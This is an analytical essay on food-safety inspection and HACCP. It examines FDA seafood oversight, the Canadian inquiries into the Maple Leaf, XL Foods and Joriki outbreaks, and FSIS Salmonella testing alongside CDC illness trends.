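FDA also did not know how many plants it was supposed to inspect. Most seafood firms did not have to register, so the agency looked for them in the Yellow Pages, trade magazines and consumer complaints. It had about 3,600 on its list, and officials and industry representatives thought the true number was higher.

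Unlike FSIS, FDA cannot stop production by withdrawing its inspectors. It sends a warning letter, and if the firm does not fix the problem, the agency can go to court to seize the product or block its distribution. FDA decided that, unless the danger was immediate, violations found in the first year's inspections would lead to advice, those found in the second year to warning letters, and those found in the third year to court action.

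### How many firms had a sound plan

According to GAO, 44 percent of firms had a complete plan in 1999, up from 31 percent in 1998. These figures count only firms that had a plan at all. CSPI's *GAO gives failing grade to FDA seafood HACCP program* said that more than half the industry lacked adequate plans, which overlooks the firms that needed none. FDA's counts for 1999 are clearer:

| What inspectors found | Products | Share |
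|---|---|---|
| No plan needed | 1,055 | 30% |
| Plan needed, but the firm had none | 542 | 15% |
| Plan with serious deficiencies | 1,080 | 31% |
| Complete plan | 848 | 24% |
| All products inspected | 3,525 | 100% |

So only about a third of the products that needed a plan had a complete one.

FDA (2000), the agency's first evaluation of the program, reported a more favorable figure. It found that 54 percent of the firms inspected in 1999 had a satisfactory system, counting both the plan and how the firm carried it out. But complete plans and products that inspectors had excused from having a plan already add up to 54 percent, and the excused products make up more than half of that. Either practically every firm with a complete plan also followed it properly, or the figure hardly measured whether firms followed their plans.

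FDA had a fair point about its strict grading. A firm failed if it got any one of five components wrong for any hazard, though firms got 79 percent of the components right on average. Some also failed because they had set needless limits. A plant that stores fish on ice might promise to keep its cooler below 40°F, then ignore a brief rise because the ice kept the fish cold. Inspectors often marked that as a failure to take corrective action. A better limit would have been to keep the fish covered with ice.

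Other faults were more dangerous. In 1999, 40 percent of the plans for cooked ready-to-eat products lacked adequate time and temperature limits, without which Listeria can survive cooking.

A plan could also be complete and still omit a hazard that FDA warned the public about. The agency told companies not to list methylmercury, reasoning that most species contain little of it and people seldom eat the expensive ones that contain more. Yet nine of 18 samples of imported shark and swordfish had reached or exceeded FDA's action level, and the agency was advising pregnant women not to eat either fish.

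Raw oysters, clams and mussels come under a separate program, in which states inspect processors two to four times a year and the rules set many of the critical limits. FDA specialists accompanied state inspectors on 230 visits in 1999. They found adequate limits in 75 percent of the shellfish plans, compared with 60 percent for cooked ready-to-eat seafood and 67 percent for fish such as tuna. Shellfish firms were worse at keeping monitoring records, perhaps because their HACCP requirements started a year or two later. The government limits probably helped firms write better plans, though frequent inspections may have too.

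### Inspections on paper

GAO also read 97 randomly chosen inspection records from FDA's Florida, New England and Seattle districts. It estimated that inspectors had found at least one serious violation in 55 percent of the inspections where the product had a plan. The sample was small, so the true share could be from 42 to 68 percent. Poor monitoring records were the most common fault, at 31 percent. Critical limits were inadequate in 23 percent, and 16 percent of the plans omitted a likely hazard.

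In about 48 percent of inspections, the plant was not making the product chosen for inspection that day, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. FDA's manual told inspectors to come back and watch, but they generally did not, and district officials blamed a lack of staff. An inspector who only reads the log has nothing to compare it with and would miss false entries like those the former poultry supervisor described.

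The records also showed that firms had not calibrated thermometers and other instruments in an estimated 30 percent of the cases where inspectors had checked. Without calibration, even an honest daily log can contain wrong temperatures.

### Firms and boats outside the rule

Of the 1,055 products that inspectors exempted in 1999, 516 were at warehouses and repacking firms, where inspectors judged that storage posed no significant hazard. FDA said that most warehouses do not handle high-risk fish and that frozen fish stays frozen through a power cut. GAO accepted that some exemptions were right but doubted that so many were. Some fish must stay cold to be safe, and without a plan nobody has to record that it stayed cold. FSIS, by comparison, knew of no kind of meat or poultry plant where it could assume that no hazards were likely.

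Boats were a bigger gap. The rule exempted vessels that only head, gut or freeze fish to preserve it until they land, but a plant on shore doing the same work had to comply. FDA had 250 vessels on its list, but an official in just one district thought 400 to 800 there might do some processing.

FDA argued that inspecting the fleet would overwhelm the agency, and that some crews would stop gutting fish at sea to avoid the rule, which could make the fish less safe. Those concerns are sensible, but FDA had not counted the boats or assessed what they did, so it could not know how much risk it was leaving out.

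### Months before a warning

FDA headquarters was supposed to approve a warning letter within 15 working days of a district's request. In 2000, approval took an average of 73 days, and 49 of 52 letters were late. Headquarters said it had to check that the letters matched agency policy. Many apparently did not, because it approved only 5 percent of the districts' drafts as written. Two-thirds of the letters that GAO reviewed from the 1999 inspections concerned high-risk products.

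In February 2001, two weeks after GAO's report, FDA (2001) announced what it called a mid-course correction. It would concentrate on firms that needed to control pathogens, handled fish that can form histamine (which causes an allergic-type reaction), or had no HACCP plan. It promised more frequent inspections of firms that broke the rules, more laboratory testing, better training and, where appropriate, enforcement action. According to GAO, FDA later reported that it had cut the average review of a warning letter to 20 days in fiscal year 2001, an improvement that did not require a new law.

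### Better records, but no measure of safer fish

FDA's best evidence for the program came from a 1992 survey of three high-risk parts of the industry. Among makers of cooked ready-to-eat seafood, 11 percent were monitoring properly for pathogens in 1992, 53 percent in 1998 and 62 percent in 1999. Among firms handling fish that can form histamine, the share keeping adequate monitoring records rose from zero to 77 percent, then fell to 74 percent. The share of ready-to-eat plants with properly maintained food contact surfaces also rose, from 52 to 84 percent.

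Most of the gain in monitoring came before FDA had inspected firms a second time. The rule, the two-year grace period and the compulsory training probably caused much of it, although six years separated the first two measurements and some firms may have improved anyway. FDA had also started inspecting more often, so these figures cannot separate the effect of HACCP from the effect of more frequent inspections. The industry started from a low base, since companies had not generally needed to understand food safety hazards to process fish.

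None of this measured contamination. FSIS had tested meat for Salmonella before HACCP and could compare later results with that baseline, but FDA had no baseline for seafood. In 1999, FDA laboratories found hazards in about 20 percent of the domestic samples they tested for biological contamination, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary fish because FDA had chosen samples it already suspected.

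FDA replied that seafood has many hazards and no single one to track. But two toxins accounted for 88 percent of confirmed seafood outbreaks in 1997. One of them, scombrotoxin, forms when fish such as tuna and mahi-mahi get too warm after the catch, and cooking does not destroy it. FDA could have surveyed histamine in those species before the rule and again later. The agency told GAO that it generally agreed with the need to develop baseline data.

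FDA did have an older measure, which counted a firm as compliant unless its product was contaminated. Compliance on that measure was already above 90 percent before HACCP began, and FDA said it stayed essentially unchanged afterward. The measure had little room to improve, and FDA usually sampled only when conditions in a plant looked bad, but it was the closest thing the agency had to a measure of results.

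Levitt, who ran FDA's food safety center, wrote in *Letter from Center Director* that the program had "increased the margin of safety" for consumers. The letter introduced FDA's second evaluation. Levitt's claim is plausible because cooling tuna properly prevents scombrotoxin, but compliance rates cannot show how much illness the program prevented.

### Did the threat of a visit matter?

In *Was It Something I Ate?* (2005), Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues tested whether inspections changed what firms did, using records of 14,255 inspections at 4,443 American plants from the start of the program to June 2002. A journal version appeared in 2008.

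They first estimated how long each plant would go between inspections, based on its size, products, region and past violations. From that they calculated each plant's chance of being inspected at any moment, given the time since its last inspection. They then checked whether plants with a higher chance of inspection had fewer violations.

Those plants did have fewer violations of both the older sanitation rules and HACCP, but the effect was statistically significant only for the sanitation rules. One possible reason is that a manager who expects an inspection can clean the floor but may not know how to set a correct cooking limit.

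The study's measure of the threat rises with the time since the last visit, but a plant with a longer gap has also had longer to fix its faults, so part of the apparent deterrence could come from the extra time. The data also begin with the HACCP program, so they cannot show how the same firms would have behaved without it.

The results on FDA's own conduct are more troubling. FDA said it inspected every year, but the estimated average gap between inspections was 610 days, or about 20 months. Plants with a past HACCP violation waited about 10 percent longer for their next inspection than similar plants without one, and plants that needed a plan but had none waited 16 percent longer. Among the products FDA had named as priorities, makers of smoked fish were inspected sooner, but plants handling histamine-forming fish or cooked ready-to-eat products were not. Large size was the main factor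 that brought inspectors back sooner, which may make sense if large plants feed more people.

The share of inspections that found HACCP violations fell from almost 54 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2001. But firms that complied with HACCP were no more likely to comply with the sanitation rules later, even though FDA had expected the two to support each other.

### Fish from abroad

Imports made up more than half of the seafood Americans ate in 1999. The law bars meat from a foreign country until the Department of Agriculture certifies that the country's safety system is equivalent to the American one, and the department had certified 37 countries by 1998. FDA was not required to certify foreign systems for fish, and it had no agreement with any country on fish other than shellfish.

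FDA relied on importers, who had to keep a written product specification and take at least one of six steps, such as obtaining a copy of the foreign firm's HACCP plan. In 1999 importers had the required papers for only 27 percent of the products that FDA checked. Thirteen of the plans on file covered fish that can form histamine, but only six of those named histamine as a hazard.

FDA inspectors also visited 37 firms in Ecuador, Vietnam, Taiwan and the Philippines that year and sent 24 warning letters. Only about half of the firms replied. Nobody had told FDA's import office about the problems, so port staff had no reason to stop those firms' fish. After GAO raised this, FDA put nine firms on its import alert.

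GAO's *FDA's Imported Seafood Safety Program Shows Some Progress* (2004) found that more importers had their documents in order and that FDA was inspecting more foreign firms. Laboratory testing at the border had risen from less than 1 percent of seafood products to about 1.2 percent. That low rate matters less than it seems to, because GAO did not think testing could ever ensure that imports were safe. It had wanted agreements that made foreign governments responsible for their own exporters. FDA had called these agreements a priority in 2001 but now said that their costs might outweigh their benefits and that it was occupied with biosecurity.

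FDA was still slow to warn its staff at the ports, taking an average of 348 days to alert them to six foreign firms with serious safety problems. Some inspectors had recommended holding the fish immediately, but policy required every recommendation to go to headquarters first. Six firms is a small sample, but FDA officials agreed that such delays were unacceptable.

### Fewer visits after 2006

The annual inspections did not last. FDA's evaluation for fiscal years 2006 to 2014 reports that domestic inspections fell by 64 percent, from 2,338 to 845. If FDA still had about 4,100 processors on its list, as it did around 2001, it would have inspected each one about once every five years, less often than before HACCP. A 2011 law set minimum inspection frequencies based on risk.

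The scores rose and then fell back:

| Average success rate | 1998 | 1999 | 2006 | 2009 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components of the plan | 69% | 79% | 88% | 88% | 79% |
| Carrying out the plan | 74% | 80% | 84% | 87% | 82% |

FDA blamed much of the decline on a new edition of its hazard guide in April 2011, which firms needed time to absorb. The new edition cannot explain the whole decline, because the combined average had already dropped from 88 to 84 percent in fiscal year 2010. FDA was also concentrating its inspections on riskier products and firms with bad records, so the average could fall without any firm getting worse. Fewer visits may also have made firms careless, but the figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

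The new guide also narrowed the exemptions by requiring controls on allergen labels. The share of inspections where no plan was needed fell from 28 percent in 2009 to 10 percent in 2014. Many firms had previously been exempt because of how FDA defined a hazard.

Importers did much worse than processors throughout, and FDA thought its low rate of inspection was a likely reason. The latest evaluation FDA lists, *Seafood HACCP*, covers the years only up to 2014, although FDA issued another edition of the hazard guide in June 2022.

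## Canadian inquiries after the Maple Leaf and XL Foods recalls

After outbreaks in 2008 and 2012, the Canadian government appointed investigators who could see what the companies had known as well as what inspectors had recorded. American auditors mostly had to rely on inspectors' records. Maple Leaf and XL Foods both had test results that should have warned them, but neither had analysed the results properly.

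### The company's tests and the inspector's list

Health Canada, the federal health department, sets the country's food safety standards, and the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA) enforces them. Meat plants that export or sell outside their province must register with the federal government, and since 2005 they have had to use HACCP. The CFIA must endorse each plant's plan, a step that FSIS rejected for American plants in 1996.

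The Listeriosis Investigative Review gives the fullest description of the system. It is the July 2009 report of Sheila Weatherill, whom the prime minister appointed to investigate the first outbreak. Company microbiologists swab the equipment and test for bacteria. Quality assurance staff check temperatures and charts in teams of at least three, with one person doing a task, another monitoring it and a third verifying it. The CFIA inspector works through a list of tasks called the Compliance Verification System (CVS), which the agency introduced in nearly 400 meat plants in April 2008.

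Inspectors use the CVS tasks to check that the plant's plan is sound and that the plant follows it. They do some tasks daily and others monthly or yearly, depending on the risk. At a plant making ready-to-eat meat, the inspector verified the cleaning program once a month. The CFIA was also supposed to audit each plant's main controls every two years.

The inspectors' union and the government disagreed about how much of this work took place on the plant floor. Bob Kingston, president of the Agriculture Union and an inspector for 25 years, told the House of Commons Subcommittee on Food Safety (*Evidence*, 2009) that an inspector doing paperwork in an office learns little from plant employees. In his written submission, he called official statements about floor time misleading. He estimated that the CVS tasks took about 800 hours for one ready-to-eat plant, presumably per year, since he thought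 two such plants would fill an inspector's time. Weatherill could not settle the matter, since the CFIA had launched the system without a detailed assessment of how many people it needed, and she could not establish how many it had for the work.

### Positive swabs at Bartor Road

Maple Leaf Foods' Bartor Road plant in Toronto made sliced deli meat, some of it in large packages for hospitals and nursing homes. In 2008, Listeria from the plant made 57 people ill in seven provinces, and 22 of them died. Almost 80 percent had lived in a care home or stayed in a hospital that served the meat. The company had developed a low-sodium recipe that suited these customers but made it easier for Listeria to grow. Weatherill heard that sales of the large packages had risen from 20 cases a week to 2,000 or more, but Maple Leaf did not tighten its controls to match.

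The plant had a good reputation. It had adopted HACCP in 1999, six years before it had to, and it routinely met federal requirements. It also swabbed its equipment for Listeria, which Health Canada recommended but no regulation required. Its swabs kept finding the bacteria:

| Period | Company's Listeria swabs | Federal inspection and the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Summer and fall 2007 | Positives on lines 7 and 8 every two to three weeks | Inspectors still use the system that preceded CVS |
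| February 2008 | More positives on line 7 | No audit this year |
| March and April 2008 | More positives on line 8 every two to three weeks | CVS begins in April |
| Week of May 19, 2008 | Positives on lines 7 and 8 | First known illness follows on June 3 |
| Week of June 23, 2008 | Further positives | First death came on June 17 |

Each time a swab tested positive for *Listeria*, workers sanitized the equipment and swabbed again, and the new swabs came back negative. Health Canada's policy then allowed the plant to keep shipping. Staff treated every positive as a separate incident. Maple Leaf's own policy called for analysing trends, and the company had paid for software to compile the results, but nobody at the plant or head office did the analysis. Nobody tested the positives further to see whether they were *Listeria monocytogenes*, the species behind the outbreak. Plant staff told head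 office about the repeated positives, but managers did not tell the chief executive because they thought the cleaning had worked.

After the outbreak, an expert panel hired by Maple Leaf concluded that the most probable source was meat residue deep inside the slicers on lines 8 and 9. The company said that taking the slicers apart to clean them would have closed the plant for three days, though Weatherill also heard that the job could take much less time. A chart of the test results would have given managers a good reason to open the slicer on line 8. It might not have led them to line 9, since the positive results that Weatherill lists by line came from lines 7 and 8.

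Maple Leaf began recalling meat on August 17. The CFIA had opened its investigation ten days earlier but waited for a positive test from an unopened package. Ontario's health officials told the House of Commons subcommittee that the wait had delayed the recall by several days. Weatherill thought the delays made little difference, because people had already eaten most of the contaminated meat. The swab results, which the company had been collecting for almost a year, had offered a better chance to prevent the deaths.

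### What the inspectors were not told

According to the House of Commons subcommittee's report of June 2009, the law required companies to report a finished product that tested positive, but it did not require them to report a positive swab from a slicer right away. Bartor Road's HACCP plan called for the swabs, but no CVS task told inspectors to look at the results. Inspectors did not ask about the results and employees did not mention them, so an inspector who carried out every task correctly would still have missed the warning.

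The CFIA had also stopped sampling surfaces in ready-to-eat plants, which it did twice a year until 2005. It ended the program when HACCP became mandatory, partly to match new American rules that governed exports. Michael McCain, Maple Leaf's president, told the subcommittee that the program had probably not been very effective. That is plausible, because two samplings a year could easily miss bacteria that came and went every few weeks. But after the program ended, the company controlled all the information about its surfaces.

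Endorsing the plan in advance did not help much. In September 2008, the CFIA's own experts visited Bartor Road and found several biological, chemical and physical hazards that the company's plan had left out. They also found damage to the building, poor instructions for maintaining equipment and a risk that employees carried contamination from room to room. American consumer groups had wanted prior approval of plans, but it protects people only if the reviewers can recognise that a hazard is missing.

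Audits might have caught some of this. Before CVS, the CFIA was supposed to audit the plant every three months, but it did so only three times from 2005 to 2007. CVS cut the requirement to one audit every two years. The CFIA's program for fish plants called for a full review every six months, because research had found that standards slipped when inspections were eight months or more apart.

### Too few inspectors or the wrong instructions

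Kingston blamed the missed audits on a lack of staff. He said the CFIA had about 1,200 working-level food inspectors, of whom fewer than 200 inspected processed meat. Many lacked proper training in the new system. Inspectors also believed managers had stopped authorizing overtime, so they skipped cleaning checks outside normal hours. Kingston admitted his account of Bartor Road was second-hand. He had wanted to bring two colleagues with more direct knowledge, but the subcommittee's chair had invited only him.

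He argued more broadly that an inspector on the floor notices things a log leaves out, such as condensation or a cracked belt, and that employees talk to an inspector they see regularly. He compared the inspector's presence to having a police car in the rear-view mirror while driving.

McCain said the outbreak "was not about a lack of inspection". He blamed the company's failure to analyse its data, and said that no amount of inspection would have changed the outcome. This was a frank admission, but it also suited a company that would be subject to any new inspections.

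Weatherill's findings support the union on several points. The day-shift inspector at Bartor Road travelled between seven plants, including cold storage sites. The plant was cleaned after midnight, when no inspector was scheduled to watch. The CFIA had developed training for CVS but had not fully delivered it. Don Irons, the CFIA's food processing supervisor in Toronto, was asked whether he had the resources to implement the system properly before the outbreak. He answered, "No, I do not," according to a transcript on openparliament.ca.

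But staffing explains only part of the failure. Reading a few months of swab results takes little time, and more inspectors following the same list would not have read them either. Some inspectors told Weatherill that they liked how prescriptive CVS was because they only had to follow instructions. Others welcomed it because they lacked time for thorough inspections. She heard that inspectors were not always curious enough to follow up on something unusual, and that the CFIA had not expressly encouraged them to use their judgment.

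Kingston's point about employees talking is harder to dismiss. People at the plant knew about the positive test results, and an inspector with more time on the floor might have heard about them. No one can know whether that would have happened, but it would not have required a new rule.

Weatherill was not fully independent of the government she was investigating. She reported to the agriculture minister, who was responsible for the CFIA, and her staff included federal employees, some of them from the agency. Her terms of reference also barred her from assigning criminal or civil liability. She said that nobody had tried to influence her, and her report criticized the CFIA. But it left open the staffing question, the one most likely to cost the government money. The subcommittee called for a public inquiry with full legal powers.

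### New duties to test and report

The government changed the rules before Weatherill finished her investigation. From April 1, 2009, companies making ready-to-eat meat had to swab their equipment for Listeria and report the results. Accredited private laboratories had to alert the CFIA to any positive result. The CFIA also resumed its own swabbing and did it more often than it had before 2005.

Weatherill made more than 50 recommendations, and several went further than the new rules. She wanted companies to tell inspectors about any threat to food safety without being asked. If swabs repeatedly found Listeria on a surface that touched food, she wanted the company to hold all the meat made on that line that day until tests cleared it. She also wanted the CFIA to explain what a trend analysis should involve, since Health Canada's policy used the term without defining it. She recommended that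 outside experts determine how many inspectors the agency needed and how many plants each could cover.

In December 2011 the Government of Canada (2011) published a final report on its response to all the recommendations. The agriculture minister, Gerry Ritz, said food safety was a priority. Nine months later the country had its largest beef recall.

### XL Foods

The contaminated beef came from a slaughterhouse in Brooks, Alberta, owned by XL Foods, Canada's second-largest beef processor. *E. coli* O157:H7 made 18 people ill. The recall covered more than 1,800 products across Canada and most American states, totalling 4,000 tonnes according to Reuters. The Government of Canada (2013) appointed three experts to review what had happened. One of them, Ronald Usborne, had served on an academic panel that advised the CFIA.

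XL Foods was testing its beef for *E. coli*, and in late August 2012 the plant had several *high event periods*, when an unusually high share of samples test positive. A cluster of positives suggests that contamination has spread through production, so discarding only the batches that tested positive is not enough. According to Meat+Poultry's *Review panel details beef recall at XL Foods*, the review panel concluded that no contaminated beef would have left the plant if the company had analysed its data properly, responded to the high event periods and followed its own procedures.

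Poor records then made the recall harder, because the company could not quickly tell the CFIA what it had shipped and where. Global News' *Independent review cites lax attitude by plant staff, CFIA for beef recall* reports that the plant had never rehearsed a recall on a realistic scale. The CFIA suspended the plant's license and, according to its *Timeline of Events*, let the plant restart in stages, beginning with carcasses processed under close supervision.

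The panel blamed the failure at Brooks on a "weak food safety culture" that the CFIA staff shared with the plant's managers. A lack of government presence does not explain the failure, because CFIA staff worked at the plant, whereas the inspector at Bartor Road divided each day between that plant and six others. FoodNavigator's *Inadequate response from staff and CFIA in XL Foods outbreak, finds report* (2013) describes a relaxed attitude to mandatory procedures among both CFIA staff and managers, as well as significant problems with maintenance and cleaning.

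"Culture" is a vague diagnosis because it describes how people behaved without explaining why, and it gives a manager little to fix. But the panel's finding does separate this case from Bartor Road, where inspectors had no instruction to look at the data that mattered. At Brooks, the CFIA's staff had duties that, in the panel's words, "were not always met". Hiring more people would not have been enough if they had picked up the same habits. The union's comparison with a police car is also weaker if inspectors do not always enforce the rules.

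After the review, the government promised surprise spot checks on food plants, according to Country Guide's *XL beef recall revealed ‘weak safety culture’* (2013). Outsiders making such checks would not have become used to a plant's faults.

### Two plants out of hundreds

The inquiries explain well how each failure happened, because investigators could follow one contaminant through one plant's records, staff and machines. They cannot show how often such failures occur. Governments and journalists pay attention to plants after people fall ill, and Weatherill did not count how many of Canada's roughly 400 other meat plants had recurring positive tests that no one had analysed. Some may have had the same problem and avoided an outbreak by luck. Others may have found a pattern and fixed the problem, which would be a success for HACCP, but no inquiry would examine it.

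Warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were. Listeria is common in meat plants, and many positive swabs never lead to an outbreak. The Bartor Road staff followed the standard procedure at the time.

The inquiries do not show that the old inspection system would have done better. The positive tests at Bartor Road began in 2007, before CVS replaced the old system, and inspectors missed them under both, though Weatherill's report is sometimes read as a verdict on CVS. A traditional inspector could not have seen bacteria inside a slicer. Nelson Vessey, a former CFIA auditor, told the subcommittee that a good program for auditing equipment might have found the problem, which would have required someone to take the machine apart.

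Reported listeriosis cases in Canada rose from 85 in 2003 to 140 in 2007, but the increase started before HACCP became mandatory for meat plants and the figures cover all foods, so they don't settle the question either.

### The plant that the CFIA did not rate as high risk

By 2024 the Safe Food for Canadians Regulations had extended the requirements for licences and written safety plans to many food companies besides meat plants. The CFIA could not inspect all of them often, so it used a computer model to estimate the risk at each plant and decide which to inspect first.

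In the summer of 2024, Listeria in plant-based drinks sold under the Silk and Great Value brands caused 20 confirmed illnesses and three deaths, according to Public Health Ontario's *Investigation Highlights How a 2024 Listeria Outbreak In Canada Was Linked to* (2026). A contractor, Joriki, had made the drinks in Pickering, Ontario. The CFIA had not rated the plant as high risk, based on the type of food and how the plant made it, and a three-year survey that ended in 2022 had found no Listeria in samples of such drinks. CTV News' *Plant-based milk facility did not follow listeria prevention protocol* reports that the agency therefore did not do a license inspection before the outbreak.

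The CFIA found only afterwards that Joriki had not been properly swabbing its equipment or testing its finished drinks for Listeria. A duty to report positive results has no effect if a company doesn't test for them. Maple Leaf had collected the evidence but failed to use it, whereas Joriki may never have collected much of it. According to Food Safety Magazine, the CFIA never confirmed where in the plant the bacteria came from.

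Accounts of how often inspectors visited the plant differ. The CFIA says it went there in 2018, 2019, 2023 and 2024 in response to complaints about allergens, an odd taste and mold. Richmond News' *The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's reliance on third-party audits is a risk* cites a Globe and Mail investigation that found no inspector had visited in the five years before the outbreak. The 2024 visit may have come after the outbreak began, but the 2023 visit is hard to reconcile with the Globe's finding unless the newspaper did not count visits about complaints. Neither account includes a full inspection.

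The Richmond News article also discusses the CFIA's use of private audits that companies pay for. An agency official said that these were a minor factor in the model and never replaced government inspections. Even if so, a company's good marks could still have lowered its priority for inspection, leading the CFIA to plan fewer visits.

Lawrence Goodridge, a food safety professor at the University of Guelph, was among the experts who reviewed inspection records that journalists obtained through a freedom-of-information request. He says in Narcity's *FOI documents suggest plant-milk facility was 'haven for listeria,' experts say* that the CFIA should have inspected the plant much more often and that "this could have been prevented". The agency answered that companies are responsible for making safe food and that its job is to inspect according to risk. That fairly describes the law, but the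 dispute was about whether the CFIA had judged the risk correctly.

The CFIA's ERA model rated Joriki partly by the kind of product it made, and plant-based drinks had never caused a known listeriosis case in Canada. A low rating meant no full inspection, so the CFIA had little chance of learning that the plant was skipping its tests. More data from the same sources would not fix this weakness. Proulx (2025), in *Listeria recall exposes flaws in CFIA's ERA model*, considers the model quite useful in concept. Ranking plants by risk makes sense when inspectors are scarce, provided that some visits are independent of the ranking.

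The CFIA said in its *Statement on the conclusion of the food safety investigation* (2024) that its inspector general would review the case, inspect other makers of plant-based products and study trends in complaints. It has since said that it is changing the model to account for complaints and past trends. That should raise the priority of a plant like Joriki's, where customers had complained of mold. The change would help less with a plant that has no complaints and no inspection history, which the CFIA could find out about only by choosing some plants at random.

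## Pathogen tests and illness figures since 1996

Two sets of government figures give a better indication than an inquiry into one outbreak of whether food became safer or more dangerous after 1996. FSIS tests raw meat for Salmonella, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts laboratory-diagnosed infections in people. The tests are decent evidence that raw meat carried less Salmonella within a few years of the HACCP rule. The illness counts are much harder to interpret, and those for Salmonella have changed little since the late 1990s.

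### Fifty-one chickens

FSIS originally judged each plant on a set of Salmonella samples and limited how many could test positive. According to GAO, a set was 51 samples for broilers (young chickens raised for meat) and 82 for steers and heifers.

FSIS based the limits on surveys it ran before the rule, which found Salmonella on 20 percent of broilers. A limit of 20 percent would have allowed ten positives in 51 samples, and a plant whose true rate was 20 percent would have failed 44 percent of the time by chance. FSIS therefore set each limit so that a plant operating at the standard would pass 80 percent of the time, according to its *Progress Report on Salmonella Testing of Raw Meat and Poultry Products, 1998-2002*. For broilers, that meant allowing 12 positives.

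If the samples are independent and a plant's true rate is p, its chance of passing is the sum of C(51, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵¹⁻ᵏ for k from 0 to 12. The table gives this chance for several rates, under both the limit of 12 positives and the limit of five that FSIS adopted in 2011.

| Share of the plant's birds with Salmonella | Chance of passing, 12 allowed | Chance of passing, 5 allowed |
|---|---|---|
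| 7.5% | Over 99.9% | 82% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 60% |
| 20% | 79% | 4% |
| 30% | 20% | Under 0.1% |

The original limit was lenient. A plant with a 30 percent positive rate, 1.5 times the standard, would fail a given set of tests about 80 percent of the time. It had about a 50 percent chance of failing three sets in a row, which could lead to suspension.

The poultry industry and its critics give different figures for the 2011 limit. The National Chicken Council's *Salmonella Pathogen Reduction Performance Standard* (2019) says FSIS cut the standard from 20 percent to 9.8 percent, while the Consumer Federation of America gives the new figure as 7.5 percent. Both seem to be right. The limit allows five positives in 51 samples, which is 9.8 percent. A plant with a true rate of 7.5 percent would pass about four times in five, and FSIS defined the old 20 percent the same way, so the fair comparison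 is 20 with 7.5.

FSIS took 15 years to make that change, although it had promised in 1996 to repeat its surveys and adjust the targets. In 2016 it added standards for chicken parts and revised those for ground poultry. It now counts positive samples over a moving 52-week window. A plant making ground chicken can have 13 positives in 52 samples and still meet the standard, according to FSIS's *Performance Standards Salmonella Verification Program for Raw Poultry Products*.

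### Salmonella on raw meat

The *Progress Report* compares the first five years of testing with surveys done before HACCP. The table gives the percentage of samples that tested positive.

| Product | Before HACCP | 1998 | 2000 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers | 20.0 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| Market hogs | 8.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Cows and bulls | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Steers and heifers | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
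| Ground beef | 7.5 | 6.4 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Ground chicken | 44.6 | 4.2 | 13.8 | 29.1 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9 | 36.5 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Every product had less Salmonella in 2002 than before the rule, and the fall was large and steady for ground turkey and ground beef. Some of the other figures mean little, such as the 4.2 percent for ground chicken in 1998, which is one positive in 24 samples.

FSIS warned against reading the figures as a national trend. It had weighted its earlier surveys by each plant's output, but the later results count every sample equally, and the plants it tested changed from year to year. For example, the share of positive hog samples rose from 5.8 percent in 1998 to 9.8 percent in 1999, yet at large plants it fell from 5.8 to 1.8 percent. The overall share rose because small plants, where 18 percent of samples were positive, entered the program that year.

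Broilers are the most interesting case because large plants had many samples every year. The Salmonella rate at these plants was 10.8 percent in 1998, 7.5 percent in 2000 and 10.9 percent in 2002. It had roughly halved by 1998, the first year of HACCP, but was about the same four years later. The rise after 2000 is too big to be chance, though a different mix of plants could explain some of it.

The averages also don't show how bad some plants were. Over the five years, 10.9 percent of broiler samples were positive. If every plant had been at that average, fewer than one sample set in 100 would have failed, but about one in ten did. Some plants must have had Salmonella on far more than 20 percent of their birds.

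After a court stopped FSIS from closing a plant over failed Salmonella tests alone, the agency began in 2006 to sort plants by how their results compared with the standard. It also began to publish the results of plants with more than half the positive tests the standard allowed. Publication could embarrass a poor performer even if FSIS could not shut it down.

The series is hard to extend further because FSIS changed how it sampled. For some years it concentrated its testing on plants with the most positives, and it later replaced sets with the moving window. The recent rates for chicken plants with and without line-speed waivers look better than those of 2002, but they come from a different sampling program.

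Carcass tests also missed much of what people buy. In 2012 FSIS surveyed chicken parts, such as breasts and wings, and found Salmonella on 24 percent of them, about three times the standard it had just set for whole birds. With no standard for parts, few plants tested them. A 2014 FSIS review, cited by the Consumer Federation of America, found that 73 percent of plants tested carcasses for Salmonella but only 4 percent tested parts.

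The parts standard, announced in 2016, is the closest thing to a test of what a standard can do. FSIS had assumed that it would cut the share of contaminated samples by 30 percent. A Food Safety Magazine headline gives the reduction as 75 percent, based on an FSIS comparison of parts before and after the change. The comparison had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the standard from that of anything else the industry was doing. But a reduction more than twice what FSIS assumed is hard to dismiss, and the contrast in companies' testing makes it plausible that the standard caused much of it.

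### Counting the sick

CDC's main source of illness figures is FoodNet, a network run with ten state health departments that now covers about 16 percent of the population. FoodNet began in 1996, so it has only two years of data from before large meat plants came under HACCP, and none from before FSIS banned *E. coli* O157:H7 in ground beef in 1994.

The longest comparison is in *Tracking Illnesses Caused by Four Foodborne Pathogens Over Four Decades* (Louis, Weller and colleagues, 2026), a review by federal scientists of the government's targets for reducing illness. The table gives annual infections per 100,000 people. Its middle columns overlap because officials changed how they counted.

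| Infection | 1997 | 2009 | 2017, older count | 2016–18, newer count | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmonella | 13.6 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 | 15.2 |
| Campylobacter | 24.6 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 20.6 (2023) |
| Listeria | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| *E. coli* O157:H7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | – | – | – |
| All STEC | – | – | 0.9 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

(STEC are the *E. coli* strains that produce Shiga toxin. O157:H7 is the best known.)

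Between 1997 and 2009, *E. coli* O157:H7 infections fell by half, Campylobacter infections by nearly half, and Listeria infections by about a third. Infections from Salmonella, the bacterium for which FSIS had set standards, rose by 10 percent. Since then Salmonella infections have stayed flat, and the other three appear to be getting worse.

Much of that worsening comes from a change in laboratory testing. Doctors used to diagnose these infections by growing the bacteria in a dish. Since 2013 they have increasingly used rapid tests that detect a pathogen's genes or proteins, often as part of a panel that checks for many infections at once. The newer count includes infections detected only by these rapid tests and excludes infections caught abroad. For STEC, it is five times as high as the older count for about the same years.

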